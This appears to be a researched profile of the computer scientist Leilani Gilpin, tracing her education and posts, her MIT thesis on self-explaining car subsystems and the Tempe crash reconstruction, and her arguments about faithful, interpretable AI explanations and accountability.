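# Leilani Gilpin: from a doctorate with Gerald Sussman at MIT to a laboratory on explainable AI at UC Santa Cruz

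## Education and posts, from San Diego to Santa Cruz

Leilani H. Gilpin is a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who works on machines that can explain their own errors. Her main example is the self-driving car. If one swerves for no visible reason or hits someone, she wants it to produce an account that an engineer can use to find the fault and an insurer or a court can use to settle who was responsible. In her August 2020 CV, she described her subject as "machines that can explain themselves for diagnosis, accountability, and liability" (Gilpin, 2020). She has since also asked what makes an explanation the right one, a question she calls underexplored in the abstract printed in UC Merced's *MTS Speaker Leilani Gilpin*.

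Her field is explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods that give people, or other machines, reasons for what an AI system did. The need for it comes mostly from neural networks. A neural network multiplies its input numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through successive layers until the last one produces a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "bicycle". Training sets the weights by small adjustments over a great many examples, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason. An engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know why it labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle. Gilpin calls a component like this opaque. The more common term is "black box", which UC Santa Cruz's *shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies to ChatGPT.

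In symbolic AI, the older approach, a program reasons over explicit statements and rules, such as "pressing the brake slows the wheels." The program can list the rules that led to its answer, so explaining the answer takes little extra work. But people usually have to write the rules, and hand-written rules do badly at tasks like spotting a pedestrian in a camera image. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), Gilpin's doctoral thesis, similarly describes symbolic systems as good at abstraction and learning systems as good at finding trends in data. She would like to join the two, a combination that researchers call neuro-symbolic AI.

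She also grants that people are partly opaque. Nobody can give a justification for smelling smoke, but someone who smelled it and told the neighbours to get out can explain the warning, because the perception has a name that can be part of a story. Her work on cars mostly follows that pattern, reasoning about the labels a neural network produces without examining the network's internal workings.

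### San Diego, Stanford and PARC

Gilpin studied at UC San Diego from 2006 to 2011 and earned bachelor's degrees in computer science, with highest honours, and mathematics, with honours. Her honours thesis was on distributed algorithms for communication and robotic networks. She credits the university's computer science tutors with sparking her interest in teaching and debugging. A National Science Foundation fellowship supported her next two years at Stanford, where she received a master's degree in computational and mathematical engineering in 2013.

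Her early research included maps of brain geometry for medicine, queueing for "last-mile" transport and, during a summer at the French computing institute INRIA, simulations of smart heating. She spent the summer of 2012 at the software company Salesforce, where she helped develop something closer to her later work, a statistical classifier to detect fraud in contact data.

From 2013 to 2015 she was a member of technical staff at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), then part of Xerox, where she again worked on fraud. *Graph Analysis for Detecting Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Healthcare Data* (Liu, Bier et al., 2015) described a system for finding suspicious insurance claims, and *Graph Analysis for Detecting Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Health-Care Data* (Liu, Bier et al., 2016) gave a longer account of it. Both papers had eight authors, including Gilpin, with Juan (Julia) Liu listed first.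 By her own description, Gilpin's job included fitting Python and R scripts into the automatic process that extracted and loaded the data.

Auditors had long relied on fixed rules, for instance flagging a doctor whose billed hours for one day came close to 24 or passed it. The PARC group treated the claims as a network instead, with patients, doctors and pharmacies as nodes and the claims as links between them. One of their measures, the entropy ratio, captures how evenly a node spreads its business among its neighbours:

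ER(n) = (1 / log |N|) × Σ p_k log(1 / p_k)

Here N is the set of neighbours of node n, and p_k is the share of n's business that goes to neighbour k. A pharmacy that fills equal amounts for ten doctors scores 1. If one doctor accounts for 91 per cent of its business and the other nine for 1 per cent each, it scores about 0.22. A low score can point to collusion. In one state's Medicaid data, about 64 million claim lines from 5.2 million patients, the group found a pharmacy with $220,000 in annual narcotics sales. One doctor's prescriptions for one patient made up $161,000 of that total.

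Xerox's analysts reviewed 39 providers to which the system had given high anomaly scores. Nine looked suspicious, or 9 of 20 after the removal of cases that were out of scope or too small to pursue. Eight of those nine were already under review, so the list added only one new name. Liu and colleagues could not measure how much fraud the system missed, because a simple desk audit costs $200 and a typical criminal investigation $20,000, which makes it too expensive to check a large random sample of claims.

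Those prices also show why an anomaly score needs a reason attached. The analyst has to decide whether a case is worth the money, and a number alone does not help much. Gilpin writes in a later CV that at PARC she "started preliminary work on reason codes and explanations for medical anomalies". A reason code is a short label that gives the ground for an automated decision, such as "most sales to one patient". Her publication list has no paper on the subject, so the work was probably small, but it is the earliest in her record to involve both finding anomalies and explaining them.

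In her thesis she names two people she learned from at PARC, Liu and Johan de Kleer. De Kleer works on qualitative reasoning, which describes a physical system in terms like "increasing" and "decreasing" when exact numbers are missing or unnecessary. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 1979 with a dissertation on reasoning about electrical circuits. His adviser was Gerald Jay Sussman, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Johan de Kleer*. Gilpin went to MIT in 2015 to study under Sussman too, and the notation for change that she used most in her models of cars comes from de Kleer's dissertation.

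### MIT and "The Car Can Explain!"

Sussman is a professor of electrical engineering at MIT and a member of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Many programmers know him as co-author of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*. CSAIL lists among his research contributions the propagation of constraints through electrical circuits and "dependency-based explanation", in which a program tracks what each conclusion depends on and can therefore explain it.

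Gilpin's doctoral work was part of a project that Sussman led with Lalana Kagal, a principal research scientist at CSAIL. The Toyota Research Institute and a Sloan scholarship funded her research, and she lists herself as a co-author of the project's 2017 grant. *The Car Can Explain!*, by Sussman and Kagal, starts from cars in which a person and an automatic system share control. If the system suddenly takes over, the driver will ask why. After a crash, the police, the insurers and the injured will ask who or what was to blame. A distracted driver needs a very simple explanation, while a legal inquiry needs a rigorous, detailed one, and the project aimed to provide both.

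The program's input was the log of the car's CAN bus, the internal network over which the electronic controllers for brakes, steering, wheels and other parts report their state. In the simulated car that Gilpin and her collaborators built with a game engine, the log gained a new snapshot every 0.005 seconds. No one can work out a crash directly from this log, so the program first smooths out noise and looks for edges, the moments when something changes, such as when the driver starts to brake. It then compares the resulting time intervals to determine, for example, whether the car slowed down after the braking began or during it. The program produces a short account of the trip with the dangerous moments marked.

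One such story in the thesis describes an oversteering skid, in which the rear wheels lose their grip while the front wheels keep theirs. The car is travelling at 60.3 miles an hour when the driver brakes lightly and the driver-assistance system adds some braking. About three and a half seconds later, the driver is braking hard while turning the steering wheel, and 0.04 seconds after that, the wheel monitor reports a skid.

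A further step has to explain why this happened, and the group wrote three models for it. The first covers the car's internals and how each component affects the others. The second describes the car's physics purely in words such as "increasing" and "no change", which people find easy to follow but which proved too coarse for a skid. So the group added a third, which uses the measured acceleration to calculate the effect on the forces at each wheel and also reports the result in qualitative terms.

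Gilpin's versions of these models ran on propagator networks, a system of Sussman's described in *The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009). The system drops a restriction of ordinary programming languages, in which the value in any one place comes from a single source. A propagator network consists of cells, which hold whatever information is available about a value, and propagators, small programs that read some cells and add what they can deduce to others. Several propagators can write to the same cell, which merges their contributions.

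Their example is measuring a building's height with a barometer. If the barometer takes between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds to fall from the roof, the building is between 41.2 and 47.2 metres tall. Comparing the barometer's shadow with the building's gives a range of 44.5 to 49.0 metres. A cell that receives both ranges keeps only the overlap, 44.5 to 47.2 metres, which is narrower than either. The network can also run backwards, using the new height range to narrow the range of fall times. Falling 44.5 metres takes about 3.01 seconds, so the minimum fall time rises from 2.9 to about 3.01 seconds.

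This suits a car because evidence arrives from many sensors and a diagnosis has to run from effects back to causes. For example, low tyre pressure brings the axle closer to the road, which shortens the wheel's effective radius, so the wheel has to spin faster to cover the same distance. Gilpin's code represents this as an inverse relation between pressure and rotation rate. Gilpin notes that some real cars measure rotation rate to warn of a soft tyre. Because the system records which facts each value depends on, it can return the chain of dependencies as an explanation.

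Reasoning backward from effects to causes needs care. Slowing wheels do not prove that the driver braked, because the car may be going uphill. When the log does not match the model, either a part of the car has failed or the model is wrong. Gilpin's mechanical model covered only the brakes, the steering and the engine, and she kept it simple so that users could follow the explanations. It demonstrates the method, but it would need far more detail before an accident investigator could rely on it.

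The thesis's title page lists two supervisors, Sussman and Kagal. Gilpin thanks Sussman for teaching her "how to think slowly and clearly" and for reviving her love of programming. She credits Kagal with many of the implementation choices and with the strategy for turning the work into conference papers and reusable software. Kagal co-authored Gilpin's 2018 survey of explanation methods, two 2019 papers on monitoring and on learning from explanations, and a 2021 paper on errors in autonomous vehicles. Gilpin's lists up to 2021 show only one work with Sussman, an unpublished working paper called "Should we Fear Autonomous Machines?". Sussman influenced her methods and way of thinking, which a list of co-authored papers doesn't show.

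Kagal and Sussman also help lead MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative. According to MIT CSAIL, the initiative works with policymakers and security specialists to make networked systems more trustworthy. Gilpin worked closely with people there, which may be part of why her account of what explanations are for includes accountability and liability as well as debugging.

Gilpin calls Patrick Winston her mentor, though he neither supervised her nor sat on her committee. Winston led the Genesis group at MIT and held that people understand the world by building symbolic descriptions of it in an "inner" language and telling stories with them. Gilpin writes that he taught her to communicate ideas and showed her "the power of a good demo". His thinking also appears throughout her thesis, in which she calls for machines to be able to tell a coherent story about their own behaviour. She thanks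 her committee, Jacob Andreas, Julie Shah and Howard Shrobe, for backing an idea that drew on many disciplines.

She submitted the thesis in August 2020. Its main contribution was Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), an architecture in which the parts of a car check and explain one another. She had been a finalist for the 2018 Nokia Bell Labs Prize, for research that might change information technology by a factor of ten, and that year had also designed and taught a short MIT course on the global risks of AI. She had helped to organise reading groups on AI ethics and on the interpretability of machine learning. In 2020 she was one of the Rising Stars in EECS, an honour for researchers in electrical engineering and computer science.

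### Sony AI and Santa Cruz

Gilpin worked at Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research arm, as a Research Scientist II in 2020 and 2021. Sony AI was then developing Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races cars in the PlayStation driving simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it with deep reinforcement learning and described the work in the journal *Nature* in 2022. A neural network controls the car and receives numerical rewards for getting round the track quickly and penalties for faults such as collisions. Over a huge number of simulated laps, training shifts the network towards actions that bring higher rewards. Sophy beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players in head-to-head races.

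Sophy's abilities are all stored in the weights of neural networks, so it is opaque in the sense that concerns Gilpin. She is one of the article's many authors, but that alone does not show that she worked on any particular part of the agent. She describes her work at Sony AI only as research on "explainability in AI agents", which suggests that it was closer to her thesis topic than to making the car faster.

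In 2021 she moved to UC Santa Cruz as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering, where she runs the AI Explainability and Accountability Lab. UC Santa Cruz lists her as lead instructor of the undergraduate artificial intelligence course from winter 2022, then of a course on responsible data science, and of the graduate artificial intelligence course from 2023. Her projects still include "The Car Can Explain!" and now also cover language models, legal reasoning and mental health. As of January 2026, UC Santa Cruz still listed her as an assistant professor.

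## The doctoral thesis: a car whose parts check and explain one another

Gilpin starts her thesis from the premise that nobody can test a car for every way it might go wrong. She therefore designed a system to catch mistakes as they happen and explain why it treats them as mistakes. Following the software engineering literature, she distinguishes an error, which is an incorrect internal state, from a failure, which is incorrect behaviour visible from outside, with consequences. For example, a program that counts one step too far and overwrites an unused memory location has made an error, but the same mistake causes a failure if a safety-critical process depends on that location.

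She also distinguishes justifications from explanations. A justification describes whether something is reasonable, while an explanation adds the causes, context or consequences. Her reasonableness monitors each check one part of the car and produce justifications. ADE, the architecture that connects them, looks for failures of the whole car and produces explanations.

The idea was more ambitious two years earlier, when Gilpin (2018), in *Reasonableness Monitors*, wanted every part of a machine to be able to explain its neighbours' behaviour in light of their shared goal. If a part could not do this, that would be evidence that a neighbour had failed or been subverted, or that communication had broken down.

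### A mailbox crosses the street

A reasonableness monitor receives only the output of the part it checks, such as the caption "a mailbox crosses the street" from a vision network, and not the picture.

The program first parses the caption into an actor (the mailbox), a verb (cross) and an object (the street). It then matches the verb to a primitive, one of a few basic actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed so that differently worded sentences could share a representation. Gilpin used only Schank's physical primitives, such as INGEST, GRASP and PROPEL. To choose one, the program searches ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts, for the shortest chain of "is a" links from the verb to an anchor word such as "eat", "grab" or "move". "Cross" leads to "move", so the program selects the primitive for moving from place to place.

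Each primitive has constraints on who or what can take part. The actor in a movement has to be a person, an animal or a vehicle, which Gilpin assumes has a driver. ConceptNet links "mailbox" to "object", and an object cannot move by itself. The caption breaks the constraint, so the monitor labels it unreasonable and gives the broken constraint as the justification.

Adding "in a hurricane" reverses the verdict. The parser stores the phrase as context, and the program has a hand-coded list of extreme conditions: hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. A hurricane can push things, so the program switches to PROPEL, the primitive for applying a force. A mailbox can cross a street that way, so the program accepts the caption.

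To test this, Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions, half of them reasonable. The monitor got 18 wrong, rejecting ten reasonable descriptions and accepting eight unreasonable ones. ConceptNet caused 14 of the mistakes and the parser caused four. In one case, the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet lists a hamburger as a food and food as an animal.

A more general version of the monitor takes its rules from a separate file, so it can also check driving plans. Gilpin's script extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual by looking for words such as "if" and "because", and she kept 90. She then tested the monitor on all 24 combinations of four light conditions (red, yellow, green or none), three manoeuvres and whether a pedestrian was present. It judged every case correctly. With so few combinations, the test mainly confirms that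 the rules work as written, and Gilpin treats the perfect score as unsurprising.

She also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). The average rating was 3.94. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanations were true. The hamburger explanation also follows from its premises, and someone who saw only well-formed reasons could not tell how often the monitor was wrong. Later in the thesis, Gilpin cites another researcher's warning that relying on human ratings can produce systems that are persuasive rather than transparent.

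In her limitations section, Gilpin concedes that reasonableness should be a score instead of a yes or no. She had not tried the monitor on captions from a real vision network, and she expected it to struggle with them. Such captions often describe an ordinary scene that isn't the one in the photo, and commonsense rules can't catch that error.

Writing rules by hand is also slow, so Gilpin tried having a car learn them. A small robot car, built by Tianye Chen, drove past coloured cones that stood for traffic lights. The program was supposed to add a rule accepting an unusual sequence, such as red straight after green, if it kept occurring, and it did so correctly across 15 test sequences.

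The weak point was the step that decided whether an event was safe to learn from. It used an off-the-shelf program that scores the sentiment of words. "I saw a yellow light and nothing bad happened" scored −3, and the same sentence with "good" in place of "bad" scored +3. A sentence about a car running a red light scored as neutral, which was enough for it to become a rule. Gilpin raises the similar problem of a car that sees ambulances run red lights and learns to do the same. She concludes that a person would have to verify what the system learns.

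### Three subsystems and a synthesizer

A monitor that checks only one part of a car cannot settle a disagreement between two parts. Gilpin based her solution on committees in human organisations, whose members watch one another's work and report to a supervisor. Her simplified car has three subsystems, vision, LiDAR and "tactics" (braking, steering and power), each with its own monitor. A program called the explanation synthesizer acts as the supervisor.

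The subsystems first need a common language. Vision already produces labels such as "bicycle". For tactics, Gilpin reused the summaries of driving logs from "The Car Can Explain!". LiDAR was harder. The sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which yields a cloud of distances with no names attached. Her interpreter looked for edges in this cloud and estimated the width of whatever lay between them. If both edges of an object are at distance d and the angle between them is θ, its width x follows from the law of cosines:

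x² = 2d²(1 − cos θ)

A car 2 metres wide and 4 metres away spans about 29 degrees of the sensor's view. Gilpin's simulated sensor took a reading every 2 degrees, so roughly 14 consecutive hits at that distance suggest a car. Further rules turn position and movement into phrases such as "to the right, far away, small, slowly moving".

This worked in simulated parking manoeuvres, where one snapshot had 1,980 points. In nuScenes, a public data set of real driving in Boston and Singapore, a snapshot has 34,688. At that density there are hardly any gaps between objects, and the interpreter found only about half of the objects. For real data, Gilpin instead described the boxes that come with the data set and mark each object's position and size.

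Each description goes to its subsystem's monitor, which adds a verdict and reasons. If the verdicts conflict, the synthesizer arranges the reasons in a tree and tests them against four priorities in order: passenger safety, the passenger's perceived safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. Its definition depends on what counts as a threat, which is an object x that at moment s is moving, near the car and large:

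threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, s) ∧ large(x, s)

The passenger is safe between s and the next moment t if the car has the same velocity v at both and there is no threat at either:

velocity(car, s) = v ∧ velocity(car, t) = v ∧ ¬∃x [threat(x, s) ∨ threat(x, t)] ⇒ safe

Velocity here is a qualitative description, such as "fast" and "forward", so small variations in speed don't matter.

Oddly, none of the definition's four priorities mentions anyone outside the car. A pedestrian standing still in the lane is not a threat, and a moving one matters only as a danger to the people inside the car. Gilpin acknowledges that a car may sometimes need to rank outside factors too, but says that this reduces to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whom to save when someone will be hurt either way.

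### The crash in Tempe

Her main example is the first reported pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the preliminary accident report, which Gilpin quotes, radar and LiDAR detected her about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour. At that speed, the car was about 115 metres from her. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 25 metres from her.

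Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the resulting log. Each monitor returned a verdict:

- **Vision:** unreasonable. The same object cannot be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, so the synthesizer should discount the labels.
- **LiDAR:** reasonable. A large object is moving and the car should avoid it.
- **Tactics:** reasonable. The car has been going fast and straight for ten seconds and can proceed.

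LiDAR's "avoid" conflicted with the tactics monitor's "proceed". The object LiDAR detected was large, near and moving, so it met the definition of a threat, and the passenger-safety condition failed. The synthesizer therefore accepted LiDAR's "avoid". It discounted the changing vision labels but still used the fact that vision had detected something there. Its output began, "The best option is to veer and slow down," and then explained that the car was moving too fast to stop suddenly.

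Gilpin supplied two of the inputs herself. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian walking a bicycle, so she altered the LiDAR data to reflect the bicycle's length. She also entered the oscillating vision labels, because they were the known facts of the case. The simulation shows that her rules produce a sensible verdict when given the conflict in the right form, but not that ADE would have detected the conflict from a camera's raw output. Because she analysed the log afterwards, it also doesn't show that ADE would have detected the conflict in time.

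Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on a human operator. The system was not designed to alert the operator, who was not paying attention. Gilpin attributes the crash to an unresolved disagreement among the parts, but a synthesizer could not have prevented it unless Uber had also changed that policy.

### Scrambled labels

For a larger test, Gilpin took a small version of nuScenes with 18,538 annotated objects and corrupted about half of them at random. She gave some the wrong label. For example, a pedestrian became a traffic cone, which the monitor rejected as too tall. She changed the size of others by up to two standard deviations, to avoid obvious errors such as a car 20 metres wide. She averaged ten runs for each setting.

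| Synthesizer setting | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always favour one arbitrarily chosen subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Passenger-safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

With the safety priority, missed errors fell from about 1,353 to 315. But most of that improvement did not depend on safety reasoning, because always favouring one subsystem already reduced the misses to 3.2 per cent. The safety priority helped more clearly by reducing false alarms, which that arbitrary preference had slightly increased.

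The false alarms are a bigger problem than they look in the table, because real perception systems don't mislabel half of what they see. False alarms made up 4.8 per cent of all objects, which means the system flagged nearly one in ten of the uncorrupted ones. At the same rates, a car that mislabelled one object in a hundred would get about ten correct warnings and 95 false ones per 1,000 objects, and it would be unusable if it braked for each of them.

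The evidence was also cleaner than a car would get on the road, where a camera and a LiDAR can both be wrong at once on a wet night. The size descriptions came from the data set's own boxes, which were accurate except where Gilpin had changed them.

She used artificial errors because the public data sets are hand-curated and contain no failures, and because most of the leading programs on the nuScenes leaderboard were not open source, so she could not study their mistakes. Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2021), in *Perception Challenge*, add that it would be unethical to collect failure data by driving into bad situations. These reasons justify artificial errors as a first test, but how ADE handles a real detector's mistakes remains unknown.

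In her limitations section, Gilpin acknowledges that people have to set the priorities by hand. She considers this straightforward for a car, where safety comes first, and suggests that a system might learn other preferences from passengers' feedback. She also acknowledges that ADE requires knowledge of how the machine divides into parts, and that the parts must have overlapping information. Gilpin, Vishnu Penubarthi and Kagal presented the architecture at a data science conference in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), describing its explanations as a "debugging language". *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review of the field, cites the paper.

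### Explaining cars that learn to drive

The design's biggest problem is now its need for separate parts. Most self-driving systems in 2017 ran on hard-coded rules and many sensors, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, chose instead end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network learns to drive from raw data. The idea was contrarian then but is now a major approach. Such a network may have no vision label or LiDAR report for a synthesizer to compare. A monitor could still check the manoeuvre the network produces, as in Gilpin's 24 driving cases, but it could not trace a mistake to one part.

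More recently, researchers have therefore tried to get explanations from the network itself. The most thorough road test so far comes from MIT and the self-driving company Motional. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Julie Shah, who sat on Gilpin's thesis committee, is one of the senior authors.

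The team started with a neural planner that scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving and picks the highest-scoring one. They replaced its final scoring layer with two layers. The first turns the network's internal numbers into probabilities for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the paths using only those probabilities. The team calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts shown to the driver are the same ones that determine the choice. The change altered driving performance by less than 1 per cent on a standard benchmark.

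On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. CW-Net displayed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist while the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive that information and was choosing paths that would have led to a collision, so a backup safety system braked instead. ADE was meant to expose this kind of disagreement between parts, but here a driver noticed the odd reading and engineers worked out the cause later.

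Kenny and colleagues also tested their explanations more strictly than Gilpin had tested hers. They showed 100 people replays of drives in Las Vegas and asked what the car had perceived, why it acted as it did and what it would do if the situation changed. When the car did something surprising, people who saw the explanations predicted its behaviour about 0.6 standard deviations better than a control group, which merely convincing explanations would not have helped them do.

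The concepts were often wrong. Average accuracy was 54 per cent and precision 23 per cent, so fewer than one in four detections was correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the explanations accurate, which is true only in the sense that they reflect what the planner used. Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly recognised concept can still be useful because it shows what the planner has failed to learn. The cyclist test supports them, but a driver who sees many false readings may also stop looking at the display. In another track test, with parked cars, the team used a simpler version whose concepts did not feed into the decision, so the guarantee of faithfulness does not apply to it. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the project, that the planner was an earlier experimental one with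 "notable gaps".

Other groups have models explain their reasons in ordinary language. Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, a data set for teaching cars to reason about rare situations, six days after the *Nature* paper. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, checks the reasoning as well as the answer, with separate labels for faulty logic and for overlooked cues such as brake lights. This matters because either the explanation or the action can be wrong without the other. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a worst case in which a car drives through a red light and explains that the light turned green.

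Fluent sentences make such mistakes hard to spot. The model in *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave plausible but false explanations in about 1 per cent of its samples, such as "Slow due to traffic" on an empty road. Gilpin's monitor would probably accept that sentence, since cars slow down for traffic. Only a comparison with the camera image would show that it was false.

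## Her arguments about explanation and accountability

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), which Gilpin wrote at MIT with David Bau, Kagal and three others, distinguishes between interpretable and complete explanations. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the insides of a system simply enough, and in familiar enough terms, for its user to understand. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately. A more complete explanation lets someone predict the system's behaviour in more situations. On an empty road, "slow due to traffic" is easy to understand but false, so Gilpin would call it interpretable but not complete. By 2022 she was calling completeness "faithfulness".

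It is hard to make an explanation of a neural network both simple and complete. A printout of every parameter and operation would be complete but hard to understand, since ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to label one picture. Gilpin and her co-authors want researchers to judge a method on all the explanations it can give, from the simplest to the most complete, and they want users to be able to ask for more detail if they will accept a harder read. They also consider it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations they cannot understand.

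### Three classes of method

The review sorts methods by what they explain. Some explain processing, meaning why a particular input leads to a particular output. LIME, for instance, builds a simple stand-in for the network. To explain why a network labelled a photo "pedestrian", it covers different patches of the photo, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a weighted sum of the patches to the answers. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

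L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, L measures how far g's predictions are from f's, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original photo, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of patches g uses. A large weight on the patch with the legs suggests that the network relied on them. Because the stand-in makes its own predictions, researchers can test its completeness by measuring how closely they match the network's. But they only have to match near that one photo, so the stand-in may not show how the network handles other photos.

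Salience maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, also explain processing. Many are quick approximations that researchers can check against the slow but direct method of covering each part of the image in turn and recording how much the output changes.

Other methods explain representation, or what information a network contains in a layer, a single neuron or a combination of neurons. They usually don't predict individual decisions, so Gilpin and colleagues recommend testing them on a substitute task. They describe one such test of Concept Activation Vectors, a method for finding the direction inside a network that corresponds to a human concept. Its developers trained several versions of a network on images with the object's name printed on top. The name was more reliable in some training sets than in others, so some versions came to depend on it and others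 on the object itself. A faithful explanation has to show which versions relied on the text, and the developers could check the answer independently by testing the networks.

The last class, explanation-producing systems, consists of networks designed to explain themselves. Some have an attention mechanism, which shows how much of each part of the input reaches later stages, and others learn to write a sentence beginning with "because". Gilpin and her co-authors particularly recommend this class to designers and suggest evaluating it with human judges and tests for bias.

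Gilpin and her co-authors also explain why human judges are not enough to evaluate a network's explanations. An odd explanation may come from a fault in either the network's decision or its explanation generator, and a sensible one can hide a bad decision process. In one system that answers questions about pictures, the network generates its explanation only after it has made the decision.

### Explanations for people outside the field

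Researchers built most of these methods for programmers. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019; dated 2018 in Gilpin's CV) calls the results "inside" explanations. The public needs "outside" explanations, which would cover why a decision was made and how it could have been different. Someone refused a loan might learn that another $1,000 a month in income would have been enough, or that gender was the deciding factor. A salience map shows which inputs mattered, but not why they mattered or what would have changed the output.

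Even an accurate system can need this kind of explanation. The paper cites a breast cancer classifier that did well because it had learned to recognise the scanner's resolution, which correlated with cancer in its data. A hospital could not have told from its accuracy that it might fail on a different scanner.

The paper's definition requires an outside explanation to answer "why" and to be both interpretable and complete, a combination the review had called difficult. Gilpin did not claim to have solved this. In her May 2021 guest lecture *Explaining Explanations in AI*, she still left open whether there is a provable trade-off between interpretability and completeness.

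With four researchers at Northwestern University, she then argued against any single standard for explanations. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) judge an explanation by its purpose, its audience and the information the system has about its own reasoning. Their example is a car that drives into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer needs to know how the car interpreted its inputs, while the passenger needs to know that it hit the wall to save a life. A court needs the rules behind the decision to work out who is responsible for the damage.

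They propose a "nutrition label" for explanations, with scores for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (the level of detail) and faithfulness. A label might carry a warning that a method is 85 per cent faithful, meaning that its explanations do not match the model 15 per cent of the time. They don't show how to calculate such a number.

One part of the scheme is hard to reconcile with Gilpin's earlier position. The 2022 paper lists high faithfulness as the ideal in explanations for developers and regulators, but low faithfulness as the ideal in explanations meant to give confidence to the people a decision affects. A patient may not want the equations, but that is a reason to give less detail, which the label scores separately. An explanation that raises a patient's confidence without reflecting what the system did is close to what the 2018 review called unethical, and to what the 2022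 paper condemns as a "dark pattern", a system that people trust although it isn't trustworthy.

Gilpin and colleagues worry about misplaced trust because people accept poor explanations so easily. They cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier about as often for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. Gilpin and colleagues call the human bar for a good explanation "shockingly low". That goes a bit far, since the empty reason stopped helping when the stranger had more pages to copy. People may be more careful when more is at stake.

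*Position* (2026), a July paper on the foundations of explainability research, finds that the field still has no consensus on what counts as an explanation. It recommends that researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom. Four years earlier, Gilpin and her Northwestern co-authors had asked researchers to specify both, as well as the intended use.

### Open code, crash data and "Accountability Layers"

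Gilpin made her most political argument on 13 April 2018 in New York, at a conference of the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to developers of free software. Less than four weeks earlier, Uber's test car had killed the pedestrian in Tempe. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, Gilpin considered whether the safety driver, the pedestrian or the car was to blame. The public had little evidence beyond a video.

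She asked for the code of self-driving cars, and the data they record, to be open to evaluation. Her group could plug into an ordinary car and record its internal messages, but it most wanted to study crashes and was not going to crash a car to do so. Even the ordinary messages were hard to read, because manufacturers did not publish the codes that identify them. The codes differed between makes and models, so researchers had to reverse-engineer them. Her simulation of a Toyota Prius had only ten of these codes. The group released its own simulation and error-detection software as open source.

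Her remarks that day show why the data matters. She thought, from the few facts available, that the car probably could not have detected the woman in time to swerve, though she stressed that her group had not fully tested this. The preliminary accident report later put the first detection about six seconds before impact.

She wanted explanations from ordinary cars too. Hers had once broken down on the motorway because of a loose antifreeze cap, which she traced to maintenance the week before. A "check engine" light would only have sent her to a mechanic. If the car could have reported the loose cap, she would have known what to fix and had some evidence against the garage.

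Gilpin wanted the parts of a self-driving car to explain themselves to one another as well as to people. In her strictest demand, she said that a part whose explanation is inadequate, inappropriate or wrong "needs to be corrected or disabled." This rule is sensible for developers, who can take a part out and study it, but it is riskier on the road. According to her own review, a bad explanation can come from a faulty explanation generator, and switching off a working camera at 43 miles an hour could cause the crash that the rule is meant to prevent. The rule would also leave a faulty part running if its explanations were convincing.

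Five years later, *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) outlined how to divide responsibility for a system failure among the system's parts. The one-page paper reports no experiments. It treats a machine as a hierarchy of subsystems that communicate in a shared symbolic language. Each subsystem produces an internal explanation, which gives the reasons and dependencies behind its behaviour to justify its actions to the other subsystems. The machine then combines these into a system explanation, a mostly causal chain that a person can read at different levels of detail.

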